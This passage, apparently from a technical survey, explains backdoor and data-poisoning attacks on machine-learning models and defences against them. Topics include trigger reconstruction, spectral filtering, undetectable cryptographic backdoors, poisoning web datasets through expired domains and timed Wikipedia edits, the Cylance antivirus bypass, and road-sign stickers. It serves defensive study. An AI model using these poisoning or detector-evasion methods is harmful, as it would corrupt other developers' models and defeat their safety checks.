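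An outlier test then compares the masks. Suppose ten classes have masks of 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88 and 95 pixels. The median is 76, and the median distance from it is 9. The smallest mask is 64 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 64 / (1.4826 × 9) = 4.8. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data are bell-shaped. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

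All six backdoored models scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. The test was less precise at identifying which class the attacker had chosen. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, the test flagged the right person and 23 others. Checking every person took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, although a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

The reconstructed triggers differed from the originals. For a digit classifier whose trigger was a 16-pixel white square, the search found a 12-pixel version in the same place. For a face-recognition model whose attacker had tuned a large trigger to particular neurons, the reconstruction was less than a tenth the size of the original and in a different part of the picture. But every reconstruction worked at least 97.5% of the time, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that a poisoned network responds to many triggers.

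A reconstructed trigger can be used to repair a model even if it doesn't exactly match the original. Wang and colleagues stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of a small training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the sample once. The original trigger's success rate fell from over 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. After the same amount of training on clean pictures alone, the four BadNets backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time.

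### Triggers that escape the patch search

The search depends on the trigger being small. On 32-by-32-pixel images of German road signs, it failed when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. It might also miss a faint pattern covering the whole image. At 20% opacity, the pattern's mask values add up to 205, compared with 196 for the 14-by-14 square, although the search might find a smaller substitute. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, note that the method also misses triggers that are not fixed patterns of pixels, such as a change in the image's style.

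The outlier test also works only if most classes are clean. It became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had separate backdoors, even though the search still reconstructed each trigger correctly. Schneider and colleagues' universal backdoor targets all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it would leave no clean class for comparison.

A trigger that affects only one class of picture, like the sticker that turned stop signs into speed limits, requires a search for every pair of source and target classes. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Several triggers for the same target class are easier to remove. When Wang and colleagues planted nine, each search found only one, but three rounds of search and retraining brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

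### A trace in the training data

A developer who trained the model also has the training set and can search it for poisoned examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data, then record its internal activations R(x) for every picture x with a given label. If some of these pictures are poisoned, the network has learned to detect the trigger, and its activations for them should differ from those for the rest.

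For each class, the test has four steps:

1. Subtract the class average R̄ from every R(x).
2. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
3. Give each picture the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Delete the pictures with the highest scores, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

The direction v is useful because a separate group of poisoned pictures adds variance. If they make up a share ε of the class and their average lies at a distance D from the clean average, they add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the two. When this is large enough, v points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues proved that the test works if

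D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. For ε = 5%, D must be about 11 times σ. For 0.1%, which is the share of one CIFAR-10 class that five poisoned images make up, it must be about 77 times σ. The test may succeed at shorter distances, but the guarantee becomes much weaker as attackers need fewer examples.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, then deleted pictures from every class, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones. In most runs, at most one poisoned picture remained, and the retrained network gave the attacker's answer about as often as a clean network did. The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but its backdoor was already weak and stopped working after retraining. The same test on raw pixels found nothing.

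Deleting a picture amounts to giving it zero weight. This weight depends on how the network responds to the picture, unlike the spam filter's discount for strangers, which depends on the sender. The defender still has to guess the number of poisoned pictures, and loses some clean ones from every class.

The test fails when poisoned and clean examples have similar internal numbers. It missed all the poisoned images in most of the hidden-trigger experiments by Saha and colleagues, who found little separation between the two groups. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results against more conventional attacks on CIFAR-10. After filtering and retraining, the network correctly classified 31% or fewer of the triggered pictures for three of four attacks with false labels, but between 72% and 86% for four clean-label attacks. This network was different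 from the one Tran and colleagues used, so the test may depend heavily on such details.

### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

The largest body of results on trigger reconstruction comes from TrojAI, a US research programme that gave competing teams collections of clean and poisoned models to sort. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists the scores of three teams that used reconstruction. In four rounds of image classification in 2020 and 2021, the team from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. A score of 0.91 means the method rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 91% of the time. Another team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so performance depends heavily on the details of the search. Reconstruction suited more than half of the programme's datasets, but it had trouble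 when one class had several triggers or when triggers resembled ordinary data.

Newer detectors need less access to the model. *DeBackdoor* (2025) needs only its outputs and a little data. It uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes to a candidate trigger, keeps the ones that help, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. In tests with eight attacks and five network designs, it outperformed detectors with more access.

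*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) doesn't need pictures from the model's own task. For each class c, it looks for one faint pattern δ that pushes a set of unrelated pictures into c, by maximising the average of

(score of c) − (highest score of any other class),

with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255. The formula is close to that of an ordinary adversarial attack, except that one pattern has to work on every picture.

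A defender can't adjust a word by a small amount, so a search for a text trigger has to work with whole tokens. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested such searches on language models that classify text. Several methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" for some models but not others. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the paper's own method did far better than the rest.

Detection may work less well in practice than these results suggest. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on defences test against simple, visible patches, and that only about a fifth use ImageNet. They warn that this creates a false sense of security. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) observes that the common detectors all rely on structural traces that the attack happens to leave.

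### A trigger can be a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that some reliance of this kind is unavoidable. They pasted hats on some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the altered dataset tends to classify a picture of something else as "cat" when someone adds a hat to it. The added hats don't make any labels false, since cats in hats are still cats. An attacker may not even have to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make ordinary ImageNet classifiers label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

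A detector that flags every small pattern with a strong effect on the answer would flag tennis balls too. The subscribers who taught the spam filter to accept their newsletter posed the same problem, because their messages looked exactly like poison. Every defence therefore depends on an assumption about the attack or about clean data, which an attacker can try to violate. Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small, and spectral signatures depend on poisoned examples standing apart inside the network. Other defences depend on poisoned examples not helping accuracy on clean data, much as the spam filter's RONI check did, and clean-label poison can violate that assumption.

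Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature such as "contains a red square", let g(k) be the average margin by which a model favours the labelled class on examples with that feature, when k other training examples also have it. The feature's strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such example. A backdoor that works must have a low g(0) and a high g(p), where p is the poison count, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger.

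To measure a feature's strength without knowing what the feature was, researchers trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the poisoned data. They used these models to estimate how much each training example affects a model's prediction on every other example. They then searched for a group of examples that strongly support one another and deleted the most suspicious 10% of the training set.

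The assumption failed at first in one of eight experiments, where 5% of the data was poisoned. The researchers had trained models on half the data, which still contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. They had missed the part of g where the slope is steep. When they trained models on 30% of the data instead, the strength measure picked out the poisoned examples almost perfectly.

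After deletion and retraining, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An existing defence, which assumes that poison does not help clean accuracy, did slightly better in six of the eight, but it reached only 71% on one clean-label attack, where the new method reached 85%. The new method is therefore more consistent, but it requires training 100,000 models. It would also delete a tenth of a clean training set, including examples of whichever natural feature was strongest.

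### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Attackers who control the training can do more than imitate a natural feature. Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions for a dishonest trainer.

The first uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network and treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. In the bank example, the last digits of a loan application could hold the signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. Otherwise, the network behaves exactly as before.

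Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This guarantee assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help anyone make another, so only someone with the key can use this backdoor, unlike the patches that Sun and colleagues studied. However, someone who examines the weights might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

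The second construction hides from people who can see everything. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of random features, which answers with the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The training procedure draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ so that every product gᵢ · s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle of every cosine by about a half-turn, plus some number of full turns. If gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and after a shift of 1.5 it is −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the classifier's answer flips.

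To anyone who doesn't know s, the gᵢ look like ordinary random draws. Telling them from real random draws means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which other researchers had proved to be at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A spectral test that found the backdoor would therefore also solve this lattice problem, and much post-quantum cryptography relies on that problem being hard. A similar construction for another type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

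An attacker must control the training process, or at least its random numbers, to plant this backdoor. Someone who only contributes a few examples has no such control, so equal weighting is irrelevant here. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data would usually leave traces that spectral tests can find.

A client could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a client who also relies on the trainer to choose the method. The hidden-vector backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the trainer adds s can subtract one from the other to find s and reuse the backdoor. Developers also train all the layers of most practical networks, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive that.

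Retraining may not remove the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for any loss. Gradient descent never changes such a network, though a user who tried to fine-tune it would presumably notice this.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans a model's answers without first checking whether the model has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs.

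The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three steps are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without our having to identify the bad inputs.

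The same approach works for a model that predicts a number when the true rule is close to linear. Suppose the rule is 2x + 1 and an attacker has changed the model's answers near x = 3. The defender queries the model at x = 7 and x = 10, gets 15 and 21, and extends the line back to x = 3, which gives the correct answer of 7. With many input features, the defender draws two random points on a line with the original input, repeats this several times, and takes the median of the extrapolated answers. The draws have to follow the ordinary distribution of inputs, on which the model is nearly always right.

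This reduces accuracy somewhat. If the model's outputs had been 14.9 and 21.1, each off by 0.1, the line would give 6.63 at x = 3, an error of 0.37. With n features, the basic method can magnify errors by a factor proportional to n. But it requires no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed an earlier remedy that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, or corrupt the outputs for all inputs near a chosen one. Querying the model at distant points avoids that problem.

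Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also extend the method to polynomial rules and, in a different form, to rules such as shallow decision trees. Their only assumption about the suspect model is that it has good average accuracy, which the defender can test. They must also assume that the true rule belongs to one of these simple families and that the inputs follow a known distribution. No one has a comparable description of what makes a picture a stop sign, so the method is far from protecting an image classifier.

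### Backdoor defence as a game

A defender may also settle for spotting a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from some family.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier f* from the same family. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
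4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger here is a complete input, not a mark that the attacker can add to any picture. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could make the original and backdoored classifiers mirror images of each other, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. This is related to Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, learns a rule from them, and checks whether the rule agrees with the model on x*. If d = 100, ε is one in a million, and the defender uses about 10,000 inputs, the learned rule is wrong on a random input at most 1% of the time, and the chance that the sample includes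 any altered input is also at most 1%. Because x* is random, the rule almost always predicts the original answer there, and its disagreement with the model exposes the backdoor. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote improves the result further. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible error rate is proportional to d · ε, so defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

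Limited computing time changes the result. An efficient defence exists for every family that an efficient algorithm can learn, and for some families that no efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the family of all reasonably small logical circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the altered answer from any efficient search. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network, though one might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

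Decision trees are easier to defend. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in about the time the tree takes to classify it, which is faster than learning a new tree.

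## What attackers can do to systems in use: web datasets, a malware detector and road-sign readers

Most poisoning experiments start with the poisoned examples already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two cheap ways for an outsider to add such examples to the large datasets that developers download from the web.

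### Buying expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists that pair the web address of each picture with a caption or label, and anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures. Maintainers do not distribute the pictures themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The list stays fixed after publication, but whoever owns a web address can change what it returns. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users receive another.

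An attacker can take over a website's address without breaking in, by buying the domain name after its owner stops paying for it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for pictures on expired domains that were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned pictures. That is about 41,000 pictures, hundreds of times as many as the 57 that planted the sunglasses backdoor in a face-recognition model. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% to 0.02% of the least exposed dataset and 0.6% to 0.8% of the most exposed one (the paper's text and its table give slightly different figures).

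Older datasets tend to be more exposed, since more of their domains have lapsed. Expired domains held 6.5% of the pictures in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, compared with 0.3% in the English part of a 2022 LAION dataset. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

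The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. They still recorded over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

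An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace its pictures but not their captions, so the attacker has to choose domains whose pictures already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model of the CLIP type, which learns to match pictures with captions. In 60% of trials, the model assigned one chosen picture to the attacker's class. In a second test, also with 1,000 replaced pictures, a safety filter flagged a chosen picture as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted single pictures and used no trigger, so they show that poison from expired domains can change a model's answers, but they don't show how well a backdoor would work.

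### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Attackers can poison training data taken from Wikipedia even though its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on downloaded snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a snapshot that captures a malicious edit keeps it even after an editor removes it from the site.

English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the timing of one snapshot shows roughly when the next will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict this to within half an hour, though they knew the true times only to within about half an hour. An attacker needs to edit an article before the snapshot reaches it, but late enough that editors have little time to revert the change. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the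 edit. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimate that with the best timing at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many smaller Wikipedias are easier to poison because their snapshots run more predictably.

The researchers calculated these figures from edit histories and, for ethical reasons, made no edits themselves. A real attacker would also face rate limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor. At a survival rate of 6.5%, getting that many into one snapshot would take nearly 4,000 malicious edits. An attacker could improve the odds by repeating edits or picking articles that few people watch.

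### Integrity checks

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, the downloading program can recompute each hash and discard any picture that doesn't match. This keeps changed pictures out of training, whoever changed them.

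After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of their pictures. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, but they don't report how many people turn it on. Before the warning, PubFig and another face dataset already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, came without hashes. Hashes were available for the most popular datasets by then, but many users probably didn't check them, and it is unclear how widely developers do so now.

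The check discards a lot of harmless data, which is one reason to leave it off. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, lists 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the others. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's.

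A hash also shows only that a picture has not changed since somebody computed the hash. Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced a picture before that download, the replacement would match its hash.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest saving its snapshot of articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors need about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit at a random time would miss the snapshot for roughly 90% of articles. They also suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make that day. They told Wikipedia about both ideas but don't say whether it adopted either. General web crawls are harder to protect because they have neither a trusted original to compare with nor editors who look for malicious changes.

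### The same poison under different training

A poisoned example that reaches the training set may still fail if the victim doesn't train the model the way the attacker expected. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* with four attacks on image classifiers. These were the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, the clean-label backdoor of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, the hidden trigger of Saha and colleagues, and convex polytope, from the 2019 paper on transferable clean-label poisoning. Convex polytope uses several poisoned images, made so that the network's features for the target image are a weighted average of its features for the poisoned ones.

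They first reproduced each attack under conditions close to those in its original paper, then changed one condition at a time. Most of the success rates below come from 100 trials with randomly chosen images.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, with random flips and crops | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
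| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pre-trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

Two entries show no change because the original setup already met the condition. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope with standard training.

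Every attack fell below 20% in at least one row, although none of these conditions is meant as a defence. Most developers flip and crop training pictures to improve accuracy. But the attacker can adapt to some of these conditions. For example, marking all four corners instead of one helps the clean-label backdoor withstand flips and crops.

The poison fraction alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, because success also depends on the size of the dataset. With the fraction held at 1%, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 6% of the time with five poisoned images among 500, and 92% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26% over the same increase in dataset size.

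Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared six attacks under identical conditions. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and limited the changes to 8 brightness levels. Five of the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, Witches' Brew, averaged 26%. It succeeded 45% of the time on the type of network the attacker had used to design the poison and 8% of the time on an older type.

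All six attacks keep correct labels, so the results give little evidence about backdoors with false labels, which have generally been much easier to plant. Clean-label attacks have also improved since then. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, for example, needed only 20 images.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also doubted that an attacker could supply many pictures. When they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the most common website supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. Carlini and colleagues' work weakens this argument, because one buyer can take over many expired domains at once.

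### Attackers with partial knowledge

An attacker outside a company rarely knows exactly which features its classifier uses. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) distinguished four things an attacker may lack: knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, and the ability to change particular features.

Their own poisoning attack, StingRay, aims to make a classifier get one chosen input wrong. For example, an attacker who has written a malicious Android app takes harmless apps that resemble it and copies a few of its features into them. Other people then label these apps as harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the copied features with harmless software. To check that such apps would be labeled harmless, the researchers built over 19,000 of them and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans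 files with many antivirus programs. The apps escaped detection in 89% of cases.

They tried StingRay on a copy of Drebin, an academic malware detector with 545,333 features, and on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. They also tested an adversarial-example attack on a digit classifier. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the victim.

| What the attacker lacks | Poisoning the malware detector | Poisoning the image classifier | Adversarial examples for the digit classifier |
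|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Some of the features | 3–12% | 63–71% | 3–7% |
| The exact algorithm or architecture | 33–35% | 65–67% | 10–20% |
| Part of the training set | 27% | 68% | 18% |
| The training set, but has similar examples | 21–29% | 62–69% | 18–19% |

Hiding features protected the malware detector best. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features succeeded 3% of the time, and one who knew three fifths succeeded 12% of the time. Attackers who know only some of the features also overestimate their chances. When the attacker who knew a fifth of them tested the attack on a surrogate model, it seemed to work in 79% of cases.

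Secrecy gave the image classifier almost no protection. The researchers hid features by cropping the edges of the pictures, and suggest that the edges contain less information about what makes a particular picture distinctive. Similar cropping nearly stopped the adversarial examples, but that result comes from one early attack on a small network. Later transfer and query methods give an attacker without the weights better options.

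### One addition that got malware past an antivirus product

Secret features protect a product less when the attacker can buy a copy and reverse-engineer it. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, did this with CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently acquired. The product relies on a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless, and turns the result into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless.

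According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the researchers worked out which features Cylance's antivirus examined and how heavily it weighted each one. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that they also used patents, public talks and the product's logs. They ended up with something close to white-box access.

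The researchers found that Cylance's malware detector strongly favoured certain legitimate programs, including an online game. Cylance had put these programs on a list of approved software to avoid false alarms. When the researchers added harmless material from the game to malicious files, the detector classified most of the files as harmless, although their malicious code was unchanged. The score of WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. The detector also failed to stop altered malware that the researchers ran on a machine it was protecting.

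All ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 got past the detector. For a larger sample of 384 files, Skylight's summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, puts the method's success rate at close to 90%, while Vice reports about 84%. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from a group that tracks software flaws, gives about 85% and adds that the method succeeded only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. Even a 50% success rate would make the method useful to a criminal, who could try several malicious files and keep the ones that passed.

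The added material worked much like a trigger, because one fixed addition changed the classification of many different files. But nobody had planted this weakness in the model, so the material was closer to the tennis ball that makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball". Ashkenazy blamed the extra weight that the approved programs had in the scoring, and Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, conceded that the model might have overestimated how informative their attributes were. If so, the blind spot came from giving a familiar source too much weight. A developer who replaces equal weighting with extra weight for trusted sources could create the same problem, since an attacker can imitate a trusted source.

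Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) denied Skylight's claim that the method was universal and said that it got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company announced that it had added checks for tampering to the feature-extraction software, altered the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, a testing company, had altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the updated product had detected every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its report omits the number of files SE Labs used.

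The CERT Coordination Center was less optimistic. It expected the update to stop Skylight's particular addition and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this on how easily other researchers had fooled neural networks that classify images, but acknowledged it knew of no public evidence on whether program files are equally easy to manipulate. It advised users to add other layers of detection alongside the classifier.

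### Stickers against commercial cars

Published attacks on road-sign readers have mostly targeted academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three of them on commercially available cars. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The attacks use printed stickers on a sign to stop the camera system from noticing it. Unlike the yellow square of Gu and colleagues, these attacks exploit blind spots in ordinary networks.

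The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among five named cars from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public object detectors and relied on the stickers also working against the cars. The original attack code was not public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers with help from the original authors. On academic models, their versions worked about as well as the originals or better. They then drove each car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on an empty rooftop car park and recorded whether the car displayed the sign when the driver would need it.

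The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, each run three times. The stickers failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed against every car. One of the two successful combinations used an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so results on academic models poorly predicted which attack would work on which car.

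One likely reason is a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most, whereas these systems kept the sign in memory until the car had passed its location.

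With this design, stickers that hide a sign have to work every time the system could detect it. If there are ten independent chances of detection and the stickers defeat each with a probability of 90%, they hide the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. At 50% per chance, the figure is 0.1%. The same memory helps a fake sign, because the system has to accept it only once. If the fake fools the system with a probability of 10% per chance, it succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results on this basis, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

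Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Wang and colleagues therefore call it one potential factor. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably also matter, since the digit attacks that Suciu and colleagues tested also transferred poorly between networks.

The slow speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign. At 30 mph it takes under four, which gives the system fewer chances to detect it. The tests took place on sunny afternoons, and three runs per combination can't rule out attacks that work occasionally. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every car from five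 brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

They did not test backdoors, but memory should affect those similarly. A sticker that made a poisoned network overlook a stop sign would have to work throughout the approach, from every distance and angle. Wearable triggers in face recognition have often failed from some angles.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

In all three cases, researchers found the weakness and reported it. The accounts of the Cylance case describe Skylight's tests and what criminals could do with the method, but don't mention any criminal use of it. Wang and colleagues disclosed their two successful attacks to the manufacturer.

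Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. The survey is little evidence of how often attacks happen, because it measured concern.

Carlini and colleagues looked for actual attacks by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands since each dataset's release and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, one domain with more than ten pictures fitted this pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million pictures on over four million domains had changed in some way. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset at the time, but their search covered only a small part of the web and ended in 2022.

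Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware, steal data or take over email accounts, and vandals edit Wikipedia every day. An attacker could use some of the same methods to poison a dataset, and would therefore need few new skills. Security teams still treat the threat as current. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and ready-made models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

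It is unclear whether, by late 2026, anyone had found a deployed classifier with a backdoor planted through its training data. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoored classifier does well on ordinary tests and its owner has little reason to look further. A company that found a backdoor might also keep quiet about it. Even people who search hard can lack the records they need. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues could compare only numerical summaries of the old and new pictures, because nobody had kept the originals.
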